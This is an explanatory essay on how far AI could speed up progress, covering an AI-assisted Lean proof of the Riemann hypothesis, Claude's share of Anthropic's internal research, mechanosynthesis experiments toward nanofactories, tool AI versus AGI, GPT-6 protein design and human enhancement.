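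Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check every step. Volunteers certified it within a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and got identical output. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs verified the reasoning.

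Nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole proof. He and Claude drafted a version in ordinary prose, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and he decided not to publish it. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Some AI proofs are easier to understand. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had already worked out how an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis works in October.

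Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the theorem without AI and shared it months before Alpöge's announcement with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If the proof holds up, AI brought the theorem forward by perhaps a few months. Alpöge and Claude's achievement would be just as impressive, but AI would have made much less difference to mathematics in this case than the headlines suggest.

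AI has also taken over part of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the answer on a six-level scale. "Led" is the second-highest level, at which AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. None of the work reached the top level, where AI needs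 no people. In more than 90% of the work, AI at least collaborated with people.

Claude was therefore grading itself, on behalf of a company that sells it, and may have been lenient. Leniency would tend to inflate both the February and August figures, so the rise between them is better evidence than the level of either. Leading 26% of the work also does not make research 26% faster. If that part took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The figures show that AI now does a substantial part of the work that Good had in mind, but they do not show that *k* is above 1.

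### Why mathematics is weaker evidence for medicine and energy

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because it needs no laboratory. A failed attempt uses only computing time, and a program like Lean can check whether a proof is correct, so an AI can try a very large number of ideas and keep the few that work. The volunteers needed about a day to certify the Riemann proof, whereas a trial of a new cancer drug has to follow patients for years to find out whether they live longer.

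The same difficulty affects materials and chemistry. An AI might propose a thousand new battery materials in an afternoon, but chemists would still have to make and test them. Testing a battery over a thousand charging cycles of four hours each takes more than five months. Chemists could test many batteries at once, but they could not accurately reproduce months of aging in a day. For this reason, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than drug development or particle physics, even though it forecasts a century of technological progress in less than a decade overall.

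AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from those that biologists had already worked out by experiment. Nobody has a comparable record of what happens inside a living cell when someone changes its instructions, which is roughly what an AI would need to make cells programmable. Better reasoning could help biologists choose more informative experiments, but they would still have to run them.

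The astrophysicist Adam Frank points out in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026) that people gave the AI systems both the math problems and the history of earlier work on them. This counts against the idea that the systems can do science entirely on their own. It matters less for disease or pollution, because people already know, for example, that they want a cure for malaria and can give AI systems the large literature on it.

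Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence that proved the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. That would be a particular problem for the part of the argument about good decisions. A plan to end a war has to satisfy the people fighting it, and no program can check that overnight the way it could check a proof against a fixed set of logical rules.

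## What could molecular nanotechnology do, and how close is it?

Molecular nanotechnology requires building physical things, unlike mathematics, where AI has had its most impressive results so far. Its basic operation is mechanosynthesis, which means making or breaking chemical bonds by moving a molecular tool to a chosen spot. In 2026, a Canadian company used mechanosynthesis to assemble patterns of up to 18 carbon atoms, whereas a nanofactory would have to assemble trillions of trillions of atoms.

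### How a nanofactory would work

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react where they happen to meet. In mechanosynthesis, a tool holds a small reactive fragment, such as a pair of carbon atoms, and a machine moves it to a particular site, where the fragment bonds. When the tool pulls back, its bond to the fragment breaks and the fragment stays in place. Another tool can then add a fragment next to it or on top of it. Ribosomes in living cells do something similar when they join amino acids into proteins, although they work in water and make only that one kind of product.

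Drexler explained the rest of the process in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), an exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley. He compared a nanofactory with a conventional factory. Conveyors would carry molecules to the smallest devices, which would do the mechanosynthesis. Larger devices would join the resulting parts into bigger ones, and so on up to a product that a person could pick up. In the 1980s he had pictured swarms of microscopic "assemblers" that could copy themselves. According to Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, he and others later realized that these would be a very inefficient way to make things.

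A nanofactory would need an enormous number of tools. In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler calculated that one device could perform more than a million operations a second. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> atoms, so a device that added one atom per operation at that speed would take 1.6 trillion years to make a kilogram. Drexler calculated that a nanofactory could make a kilogram in less than three hours, which would require about five quadrillion such devices working at once. The robot arm designed in the book contains 4 million atoms, according to Rintamaki's *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024). Five quadrillion arms of that size would together weigh less than half a gram if they were made of carbon.

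Molecular machines would be fast because they are small. An arm a millionth as long moves a millionth as far, so at the same speed it can make a million times as many movements per second. A gram of tiny machinery could therefore produce far more than a gram of ordinary machinery.

### Why replication matters

People could not build quadrillions of devices one by one, so the plan depends on machinery that can make more machinery. If engineers started with one microgram of it, 40 doublings would produce about a tonne, because 40 doublings multiply the amount by about 1.1 trillion and a tonne is a trillion micrograms.

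Drexler calculated that a production system could double itself in less than 10,000 seconds. At that rate, a one-microgram system would grow to about a tonne in forty doublings, which would take less than five days. If the same microgram could make other products at that speed but never copy itself, it would need more than 300 million years to make a tonne of them.

The doubling time matters much more than the starting amount, since starting with a thousandth as much would add only ten doublings. Making the tonne would take more than three years at one doubling a month, and 40 years at one a year. Shortages of electricity, raw materials or cooling would also slow growth, most likely near the end, because the last doubling uses as much material as all the earlier ones together.

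### What advocates expect from it

According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Drexler expects a mature nanofactory to follow a digital design, as a 3D printer does, and to run on molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. It could make everything that modern industry makes, and more. Its goods should be cheap because the raw materials are plentiful and one nanofactory could build another. Rintamaki suggests that if Drexler's calculations are right, inedible products could be ten times cheaper and ten times better than today's, and that this may be an underestimate.

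Production should also be cleaner, since putting each molecule where it belongs leaves little waste, though the process would still use energy. The computers Drexler describes would perform 10<sup>16</sup> instructions per second per watt. He also expects much lighter spacecraft, medical devices that can treat individual cells, and equipment for removing carbon dioxide from the air.

Most of the money spent on "nanotechnology" has gone to work other than molecular nanotechnology. The US government's 2015 budget included more than $1.5 billion for its National Nanotechnology Initiative, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort to develop nanofactories. The official definition of nanotechnology covers work at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). It includes carbon nanotubes and DNA origami, which folds strands of DNA into chosen shapes, but neither can turn a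 design into a finished product such as a laptop, as a nanofactory would.

### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* about machines that copy themselves. Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was a leading advocate of public funding for nanotechnology. He feared that such warnings would turn people against the field, and in September 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that the machines were impossible.

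Smalley had two objections. The "fat fingers" problem was that a machine would have to control all the atoms around a reaction, about ten by Rintamaki's account. Its fingers would not all fit, because they would also be made of atoms. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and could not be released.

Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. His tools would position whole reactive molecules, whose bonds already hold each atom in place. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers.

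Smalley thought this comparison exposed a weakness in the proposal. Enzymes work in water, he argued, and chemistry in water cannot make steel, a silicon crystal or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. He said that holding molecules in the right positions would prevent most unwanted reactions and, with well-chosen ingredients, should be as reliable as digital switching in a computer. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "very, very short".

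Drexler won the argument about fingers, because nobody had proposed the design Smalley was attacking. But Smalley's point about the short list was a good one, and chemists could settle it only by trying the reactions.

### What later reviewers concluded

*A Matter of Size* (2006), a review that Congress requested from the US National Research Council, reached much the same view. The review committee found Drexler's ideas difficult to judge because so few experiments had tested them. It noted that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable but not how to build it. It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket, written decades before anyone reached space. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, speed, error rate or energy efficiency of such factories, and it recommended funding experiments.

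Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive in 2004, reporting that it had seen no evidence such machines were possible. But as Open Philanthropy points out, it gave the subject only a small part of two pages and seemed to have Drexler's older assemblers in mind.

Open Philanthropy consulted five specialists, including Drexler, for its 2015 review. They generally thought some form of molecular nanotechnology was possible in principle, but disagreed about how much was possible. The physicist Philip Moriarty expected it to work with only a few materials. Richard Jones doubted that engineers could get from soft machines made of proteins or DNA to the hard, dry machinery of a nanofactory, though he could not rule it out.

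Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum still object to building things atom by atom. They argue that halving the size of the parts means controlling eight times as many, and that random motion from heat undermines precision at this scale. They would rather have the parts assemble themselves. The number of parts may be less of a problem than it sounds, since a nanofactory could use the same arm design a quadrillion times. Heat is a more serious objection, and Drexler's solution is very stiff machinery that nobody has built.

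There was still little new evidence by 2024. Shvydun, Sato and Bristot complained that old, speculative papers dominated the field in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024). Rintamaki found the mathematics of *Nanosystems* sound enough to be interesting but could cite only a handful of relevant experiments. In one of the best, from 2003, Japanese scientists picked up single silicon atoms with a microscope's tip and put them back.

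### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

The new evidence comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing. The Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government have paid for its work. Its researchers include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have studied mechanosynthesis theoretically since the early 2000s.

The company uses a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp metal needle across a surface without touching it. A tiny electric current crosses the gap, and changes in the current reveal the positions of the atoms. The needle can also move atoms. In 1990, IBM researchers used one to spell "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms. But the needle is a poor tool for precise chemistry because scientists rarely know how the atoms at its end are arranged, and the arrangement can change during an experiment.

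Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this by swapping the two sides. The moving part of their microscope ends in a flat patch of silicon. Tall, identical molecules stand scattered on the surface below, and each one acts both as a needle that images the silicon above and as a chemical tool. After using one, the researchers move to a fresh molecule and return to exactly the same spot. In their first test, they pulled single hydrogen atoms off the silicon in 27 of 28 attempts.

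Their tool molecule has a small, rigid cage made mostly of carbon atoms, and three legs that attach to the surface. A germanium atom at the top of the cage holds a pair of carbon atoms, and an iodine atom caps the pair to keep it from reacting too early.

In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reported using this tool to add carbon. They worked in a vacuum at 4 kelvin (−269 °C), on a silicon crystal covered with a single layer of hydrogen. Each placement took five steps:

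1. A pulse of voltage removes two hydrogen atoms, which exposes two reactive silicon atoms on either side of a groove.
2. A higher voltage knocks the iodine cap off the tool, a short distance from the building site so that the iodine doesn't contaminate it.
3. The researchers line up the tool with the site, turn the voltage down to zero and bring the two sides together. They repeat this, going 50 trillionths of a metre closer each time and taking an image after each attempt, until something changes.
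4. The carbon pair bonds to the silicon. As the tool withdraws, the pair breaks away from the germanium, tips over and bonds to the silicon on the other side of the groove.
5. The researchers check the result with a fresh molecule.

They could also put a second carbon pair on top of the first, making a chain of four carbon atoms. In June, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reported results on bare silicon, without the hydrogen layer.

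| Operation | Surface | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Place a second pair beside it | hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Extend the other pair as well | hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) |
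| Place a carbon pair | bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | bare silicon | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | bare silicon | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

On the hydrogen-covered surface, 327 of 351 attempts succeeded. In nine attempts, the tool pulled off a nearby hydrogen atom, which was the most common identifiable mistake. Cowie and colleagues built an "X" from nine carbon pairs (18 atoms). They also built two four-carbon chains standing side by side. The carbon pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at that temperature.

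The same tool did much worse on bare silicon because it often pulled out a silicon atom instead of leaving carbon. Blue and colleagues used this fault to design a second tool that removes silicon. They replaced the first tool's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time. They used it to cut an "L" about ten atoms in size into the surface at 77 kelvin (−196 °C), a temperature that cheap liquid nitrogen can provide. When one operation left a stray silicon atom behind, they went back and removed it, which is a simple form of error correction.

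These results answer much of Smalley's criticism. The tools work in a vacuum, with no water or enzymes, and the carbon usually detaches when it should. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for people interested in cryonics, concludes that fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be design problems in these cases. That seems right, but so far Smalley's list consists only of removing hydrogen, removing silicon and adding carbon in pairs, all on one kind of crystal.

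All the researchers have worked for CBN, which has filed patents on the method and keeps its data private, so it would be valuable for an independent laboratory to repeat even one of these operations.

### What is still missing

Rintamaki lists five milestones on the way to a nanofactory: any mechanosynthesis at all, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. CBN has clearly passed the first and started on the second. Its tallest carbon structure is one pair of atoms stacked on another, and its largest pattern contains 18 carbon atoms. The robot arm described in *Nanosystems* has about 4 million atoms.

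Placement would have to become far more reliable. If every placement had a 93% chance of success, a structure needing 100 placements would come out perfect about once in 1,400 attempts. The error rate would have to be below one in a million for a part needing a million placements to have an even chance of being perfect. The redesigned tool succeeded 163 times in a row, which is excellent but still consistent with a failure rate of 1 or 2%. Checking for mistakes and repairing them would help, as it did with the stray silicon atom, but each check takes time.

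The process is also very slow. The researchers stop to take an image after every approach, whereas Drexler's devices would perform a million operations a second. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) gives low output as the argument against this kind of manufacturing. It expresses the hope that engineers will use today's factories to make tiny machines that work in parallel, then use those to make smaller and more numerous ones. For now, CBN's tools work one at a time, each is used up after a single placement, and nobody has shown how to reload them.

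The biggest gap is in replication. CBN's chemists make the tool molecules by ordinary chemical synthesis, and the silicon parts come from the same kind of process as computer chips. Nothing the tools have built can itself build anything, so the first of the 40 doublings has not happened. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that aimed to design and eventually build a nanofactory, calls a 2025 publication the first comprehensive description of an experimental route to one. The route is useful, but much of it has yet to be invented.

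Before any of these results appeared, Snodin gave advanced nanotechnology a 50% chance of being possible. The results are a good reason to raise that number somewhat, because a basic step that eminent chemists had doubted now works. They are a weaker reason to expect nanofactories soon, because nobody has tried the hardest steps. A surprise is unlikely, at least outside a secret government project. The specialists who spoke to Open Philanthropy thought anyone watching the field closely would see dangerous capabilities coming.

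### Does nanotechnology need AI, or AI nanotechnology?

Drexler himself now expects progress toward molecular nanotechnology to depend on AI. In a recent essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he returns to his 1981 proposal to design proteins that could act as the first molecular machines, then use them to build better ones. Designing proteins proved extremely hard, and progress was disappointing for about 40 years. He believes that AlphaFold and newer protein-design AI systems have removed the obstacle. Several generations of machines would still have to follow, and he expects design to be the slowest part each time, so AI would determine how fast the work goes.

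He goes further, arguing that even without nanofactories, the better robots, larger factories and automated research he expects from AI would have broadly similar effects on the world. "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary", he writes. This is a considerable concession to the other side, since he is the man who made nanotechnology famous.

CBN's experiments suggest that at least the first steps don't require AI. A team of several dozen people took those steps using chemistry, microscopes and conventional simulations. The AI help that Blue and colleagues acknowledge was Microsoft Copilot, used as a critical reviewer. Open Philanthropy reported in its 2015 review that Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, thought a powerful form of the technology might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Neither condition was met, so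 their estimate remains untested.

AI would probably help most with the later steps, when engineers have to design whole systems rather than single tools. It could also run the experiments. Nano Daily (2025) reported on a project at Graz University of Technology to build a self-learning AI that positions single molecules quickly and in the right orientation, which now takes scientists a lot of work.

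Even a very good designer would have to test its designs. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the carbon's bond to the germanium was slightly stronger than its bond to the silicon, which would suggest that the carbon should usually stay on the tool when the tool withdraws. In the experiments, it nearly always stayed on the silicon. AI might make such calculations more accurate, but it took an experiment to show that the simple comparison was misleading.

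Nanotechnology would in turn help AI mainly by providing better computers. Yudkowsky once planned for nanocomputers so fast that even a crude program could become intelligent on them, and Umbrello and Baum feared much the same thing. AI has since advanced without nanocomputers, and the systems that proved famous theorems in 2026 run on ordinary chips. A good AI chip already does a few trillion simple operations per second per watt, so Drexler's nanocomputers might be a few thousand times more efficient, though his "instructions" are not quite the same unit. That would make AI far cheaper to run, and perhaps more capable. But nanocomputers would have to be made in a nanofactory, so they could not help anyone design the first nanofactory.

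## Could specialised AI or enhanced humans do the same work?

People might get many of the inventions expected from artificial general intelligence (AGI) without building it, either by using a large collection of specialised systems or by making themselves smarter. If either alternative worked almost as well, AGI would add much less than people who rank AI first suppose.

### What AlphaFold did without generality

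Biologists had been trying to predict the shapes of proteins for about fifty years before AlphaFold succeeded. AlphaFold is a narrow program, and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) estimates that training it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation required for GPT-4, a general language model from 2023.

Predicting protein structures suited a specialised program unusually well. The input is always a list of amino acids and the output is always a shape. Biologists had a large stock of known answers for training, and they could test each new version on structures that nobody had published yet. Many other problems lack these features. One example is why some people with a high genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease never get it. Nobody knows what form the answer would take, and there is no collection of past answers to learn from.

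People picked the problem for AlphaFold, spent decades collecting the protein structures it was trained on, and now have to decide what to do with its 200 million predictions. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that a narrow program can take over one very hard step of a research project, but weaker evidence that narrow programs could take over the whole project.

### Drexler's AI services

Drexler (2019) proposed a way for limited AI systems to cover all the steps in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Companies were already using AI for services such as translation, image recognition and search, each of which did a limited job with limited time and resources. He expected developers to add and improve services until, together, they could do practically any task better than people. He called the result "comprehensive AI services", and argued that people were wrong to picture superintelligence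 as one enormous mind with goals of its own.

An AI service could have a great deal of knowledge and still do only a narrow task. Drexler's example is translation. Knowledge of chemistry helps a system translate chemistry textbooks, and an understanding of why people behave as they do helps it translate novels. A future translator might have more knowledge of both than any human expert, but it would still only translate text and would have no use for money or power.

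The collection would be general because one of its services would develop new ones. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will react badly to a drug, and no existing system can do it. One service would work out what the hospital needs, another would suggest designs, and others would build, test and later monitor the product. Developers can also automate AI research one task at a time, so AI could still improve very quickly. The improvement would happen across a whole industry, without any machine rewriting itself.

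In Drexler's view, people would keep the important decisions. His talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018) used the difficult example of military planning. The system would offer several good plans with different trade-offs and the commander would choose, so the system would not have to guess how many civilian deaths the commander would accept for a given advantage. Drexler thought decision-makers would prefer this because they don't like giving up power. His more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity."

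Drexler's proposal weakens the claim about AGI less than it seems to. In the talk, he said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose in his phrase as "general" does in AGI. A collection of services that could do most intellectual work would meet the looser definition of AGI if the whole collection counts as one system. His disagreement is with people who want to build a single independent agent. He could be right about that, and AGI's supporters could still be right about how much good such broad abilities would do.

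Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credited Drexler in his newsletter Import AI (2026) with realising before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services. But Drexler had already acknowledged in 2023 that he had expected a separate system for each service, whereas a single language model could provide many of them. He also thought that general agents looked easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them. By late 2026, companies were selling the same general models both as services and as agents that carry out long tasks.

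Some AI safety researchers think Drexler's plan leaves the main difficulty unsolved. A service that could run an entire research programme might already be close to an AGI and just as dangerous. Without it, the other services might be too weak to matter much. Drexler's answer is to divide the programme into smaller tasks and let people choose between the options at each stage. Whether that works depends on how well a large problem can be divided, and nobody has tried it on anything as hard as Alzheimer's disease.

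### The case for tool AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prevent AGI for now and encourage "tool AI" instead. He describes AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A tool may have one of these properties or, with great care, two. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo is very capable but narrow. A system that answered questions on any subject but took no action would be general and intelligent but not autonomous. Aguirre would also allow people to combine tools into larger systems, provided they could understand and control the whole. To stop companies going further, he proposes legal limits on the computation used to train and run AI.

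Aguirre argues that tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. He points out that nuclear physics already has physicists, so it needs better tools more than it needs artificial physicists. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models no larger than GPT-4 could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth if developers kept refining them.

Aguirre admits that curing all diseases would take longer this way. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so if researchers with tools eliminated it five years later than an AGI would have, about three million people would die in the meantime. Aguirre says almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits of AGI if the world waited until it was safe, but those three million would not. His case for waiting therefore depends on his belief that AGI built soon would be uncontrollable, and that new cures would be little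 use in a society that had collapsed.

It may also be hard to keep a tool from becoming an agent. Aguirre concedes that improving any one of the three properties tends to improve the others. A programmer can turn a model that only answers questions into a simple agent by writing a program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answer. Aguirre is fairly optimistic that people could manage tool AI, but his answer to whether they can is "maybe".

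### Proteins designed by a general model

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Protein designers work in the other direction, starting with a job and looking for a protein that would do it. Specialised programs such as RFdiffusion were already good at this. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general models could do it too, using reasoning and ordinary computer code.

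In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed "minibinders", very small proteins meant to attach to a chosen spot on a larger one. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein and blocking it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that for one target the model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would make the fit possible.

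OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the designs and tested them in a laboratory. It found evidence that 35 of them, or 10.9%, attached to their targets. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, gives the number for each target:

| Target | What it does in the body | Designs that attached |
|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | promotes inflammation, for example in psoriasis | 18 |
| VEGF-A | makes blood vessels grow, including in tumours | 8 |
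| PD-L1 | helps some tumours escape the immune system | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | receives signals that immune cells need | 3 |
| TrkA | receives signals in nerve cells, including some involved in pain | 1 |

The model succeeded at least once with every target, but more than half of its successes were with one target, IL-17A, so the average is a poor guide to how well it would do with a new target.

The 10.9% success rate is for a general model, GPT-6.2, working with three specialised ones. GPT-6.2 supplied the three-dimensional shapes, and SolubleMPNN chose amino acids that should fold into them. Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 then screened out weak candidates before Onava made any of the designs.

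GPT-6 did better when it started from a known protein structure and only had to choose new amino acids for it. According to Faisal, 85% of its designs attached to a target called MDM2 and 62% to VEGF-A. It also rewrote parts of antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise invaders, and about two-thirds of the new versions still attached to their targets.

OpenAI's comparisons with specialised programs gave very uneven results:

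| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised program |
|---|---|---|
| Design a protein that attaches to a target (laboratory) | 10.9%, with specialised help | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein around a required feature (computer test) | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Predict how a small molecule fits against a protein (computer test) | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predict a protein's shape from its amino acids (1 = perfect) | 0.38 | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

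The two laboratory figures come from separate experiments, so that comparison is rough. The 43.7% figure is for an unreleased model, and 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same test. OpenAI also warns that its models may have memorised some of the answers, because the structures in some tests were public. The clearest result, in the last row, is that the general models are still far behind AlphaFold at its own task.

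People who favour AGI can fairly say that a model that also writes software and proves theorems now does work that recently required a purpose-built program. Less than a year earlier, Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reported, as a first, that a general model could do new work in a biology laboratory. If progress continues at that rate, researchers may not need to build a specialised system like AlphaFold for every problem.

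People who favour specialised AI can point to the three programs that GPT-6.2 needed, and to RFdiffusion's higher success rate. The results barely weaken Aguirre's position, because OpenAI's staff chose the task and Onava ran the tests, so GPT-6.2 was working as a tool. They are a better argument against specialised AI than against tool AI. They also suggest that general and specialised systems work well together, and an AGI would probably use AlphaFold as a mathematician uses a calculator.

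### Who would run the projects?

Supporters of AGI reply that specialised tools do only the middle part of a project. Someone has to decide that protein shapes are worth predicting, and to notice that a method from one field could solve a problem in another, as Claude did, by Alpöge's account, when it suggested theta lifts for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. When six experiments in a row have failed, someone has to decide whether to change the method or give up on the target.

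People can direct specialised AI themselves, as they did with AlphaFold. This works best when a few good decisions start a lot of automatic work. If a team spends a month choosing a target and its programs then do ten years' worth of calculations in a week, the whole project takes about five weeks, so an AGI could save no more than that.

Giving people specialised AI tools works much less well when every result calls for another decision. Suppose a purely computational project needs a thousand decisions, one after another. If people take a day over each, the project will last nearly three years, however fast their tools are. An AGI that took a minute over each would finish in about 17 hours. Few projects against disease or pollution are purely computational, though, and waiting for experiments would shrink the difference.

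The supply of good research leaders is a bigger limitation. Each can run only a few projects at once, and most work in well-funded areas. Thousands of rare diseases have no treatment, and many have no team working on one. If an AGI could lead one such project competently, copies of it could lead the others too. Better tools would make existing teams faster but would not provide leaders for the neglected diseases.

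### Yudkowsky's bird and the 747

People might instead increase the supply of brilliant researchers by enhancing human minds. In 2008, Yudkowsky concluded that AI would almost certainly come first. He considered a deliberately extreme case, in which scientists scan a person's brain neuron by neuron, run the scan as a program, and upgrade this "upload" until it is far more intelligent than any human.

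He gave several reasons to expect AI sooner. A faithful simulation has to include every biological accident that affects how the brain processes information, so it would need much more computing power than the brain has. Scanning the brain would probably require molecular nanotechnology, which could also produce a desktop computer with more processing power than all human brains combined. Scientists would need to understand the brain in great detail before they could upgrade it, and AI developers could use that knowledge too. The brain also did not evolve to be modified, and even a change in its chemical balance can cause serious mental illness.

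Yudkowsky compared enhancing humans to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747. Building a 747 from scratch is hard, but easier than enlarging the bird, so he suggested building the aircraft first and then, metaphorically, having it upgrade the bird.

He was also unimpressed by milder forms of enhancement. He argued that a drug that makes clever people slightly cleverer gives the world nothing new if it could simply find someone who is already exceptionally clever. This makes sense for his main concern, which was whether humans would survive machines smarter than anyone alive, but less sense for disease or poverty. Ten thousand more researchers as good as today's best would be extremely useful there, even if none of them was better.

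Yudkowsky admitted he was not very confident that aligned AI would be easier or safer to achieve than human enhancement. An enhanced person would at least start with human values. He said he might change jobs if someone found an easier, safer method that was powerful enough. But he refused to leave AI safety work to future enhanced people, because they might arrive too late.

He has been right about the order so far, but one of his reasons now looks weaker. He thought that nobody could upgrade a mind without understanding how it worked, yet developers have repeatedly made AI systems more capable without being able to explain most of what happens inside them. They train the systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the results improve. Scientists might also be able to improve an upload by trial and error, although each failed attempt could harm something very like a person.

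### How close are enhanced humans?

Embryo selection is the only one of the main routes that people already use. Parents with several embryos from fertility treatment can compare the embryos' genes and choose which to implant. By 2025, companies in the United States were offering them predictions of each embryo's intelligence. Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Companies have since claimed larger gains, but even a very large gain would be slow to help, because a child born in 2026 is unlikely to lead a research team before the 2050s.

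Brain–computer interfaces could help adults sooner. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, had put its device into twelve people by September 2025, and paralysed patients have used it to control a computer by thought. Other research groups have turned patients' attempts to speak into text. These devices restore abilities lost to illness or injury. Making a healthy person better at chemistry is much harder, because nobody knows which signals would do it.

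Brain emulation, also called uploading, would be the most serious rival to AI. An emulated researcher could be as easy to copy as any other program and might work faster than a living one. But by 2025, the largest complete wiring diagram scientists had published of an adult brain was that of a fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. In April 2025, another group published a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, which is less than a millionth the size of a human brain.

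Emulation would also need more than a wiring diagram, which shows which neurons connect but leaves out much of what determines how strongly they affect each other and how those effects change as an animal learns. Both teams relied on AI to trace the neurons through huge numbers of microscope images, and people then corrected the mistakes. Better AI would speed up that work, so progress in AI is likely to bring emulation closer too.

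## What holds back progress when intelligence is plentiful?

Some steps in a project take time however clever the people in charge are. Bacteria take days to grow in a dish, and a power station takes years to build. If steps like these cause most of the delay in solving a problem, extra intelligence would help much less than people who rank AI first expect, whether that intelligence came from AGI, specialised systems or enhanced humans.

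### Amodei's five limits

The best-known list of what could hold AI back comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and is very optimistic about AI. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doubts both that it would transform the world within days and that it would make little difference. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he thinks people should similarly ask how much, and how soon, more intelligence would help with a given task. He calls this benefit the "marginal returns to intelligence" and names five things that can keep those returns low.

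Research depends on physical and biological processes that more intelligence doesn't speed up. Cells and animals grow at the same rate however brilliant the scientist is, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished. A study that follows ten generations of mice takes about two years, most of which is spent on breeding.

A lack of data may also hold back progress. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them. Amodei suspects that superintelligent physicists would not do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

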